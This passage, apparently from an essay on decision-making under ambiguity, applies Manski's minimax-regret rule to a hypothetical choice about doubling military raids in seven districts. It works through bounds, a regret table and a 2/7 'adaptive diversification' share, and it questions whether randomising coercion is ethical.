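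The effect of doubling raids and curfews is less clear. Suppose the auditor accepts that run 1 makes operations look worse than they are, because the army is busiest where the threat is high. She also accepts that run 5 makes them look better than they are, because the army is busiest after bad months. The effect of one operation then lies between −0.20 and +0.15 attacks. Five more operations would change a northern district's monthly attacks by between −1 and +0.75, ignoring sampling error.

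The minister must also weigh the wrongful arrests, injuries and expense. Suppose she considers the combined harm from five more operations as bad as half an attack. The table gives the total monthly harm per district, measured in attacks.

| Policy | If doubling works as well as possible | If it works as badly as possible | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep five operations | 4.00 | 4.00 | 0.50 |
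| Double everywhere | 3.50 | 5.25 | 1.25 |
| Double in two of the seven districts | 3.86 | 4.36 | 0.36 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same circumstances. If doubling works well, keeping five operations results in a loss of 4.00 when 3.50 was possible, so the regret is 0.50.

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices. One is to assign probabilities to the outcomes and choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. If only the two extremes were possible, a minister following this rule would double operations everywhere only if she gave the favourable extreme a probability above 1.25 / 1.75, or 71%. Another rule, maximin, is to choose the policy with the best worst case, which here is to keep five operations.

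Manski prefers minimax regret, which chooses the policy with the smallest largest regret. When a government can treat some places differently from others, this rule divides them:

share to double = largest gain from doubling / (largest gain + largest loss) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 1.25) = 2/7.

Two of the seven districts would get more operations, for the same reason that people spread their savings across several investments. If the government picked the two at random, it would also be running an experiment. Manski calls this approach adaptive diversification, because the government can change how many districts get more operations as evidence accumulates.

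His examples are mainly medical, and the idea is harder to defend for coercion. He acknowledges the objection that equals should be treated equally, and replies that everyone has the same chance of each treatment beforehand. That equal chance is little comfort to people whose homes the army raids because of a lottery. The calculation also assumes that militants do not move to a neighbouring district.

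After the experiment, the government might still not know whether doubling operations helped. If each district averages four attacks a month and the variation is purely random, comparing two districts with five others over a year gives a standard error of √(4/24 + 4/60) = 0.48 attacks a month. The 95% interval would therefore extend almost one attack a month in either direction.

The range should be audited as carefully as a single estimate. If an advisor extended the favourable end from one prevented attack to two, the minimax-regret share would rise from 29% to 55%, even though nothing about the country had changed.
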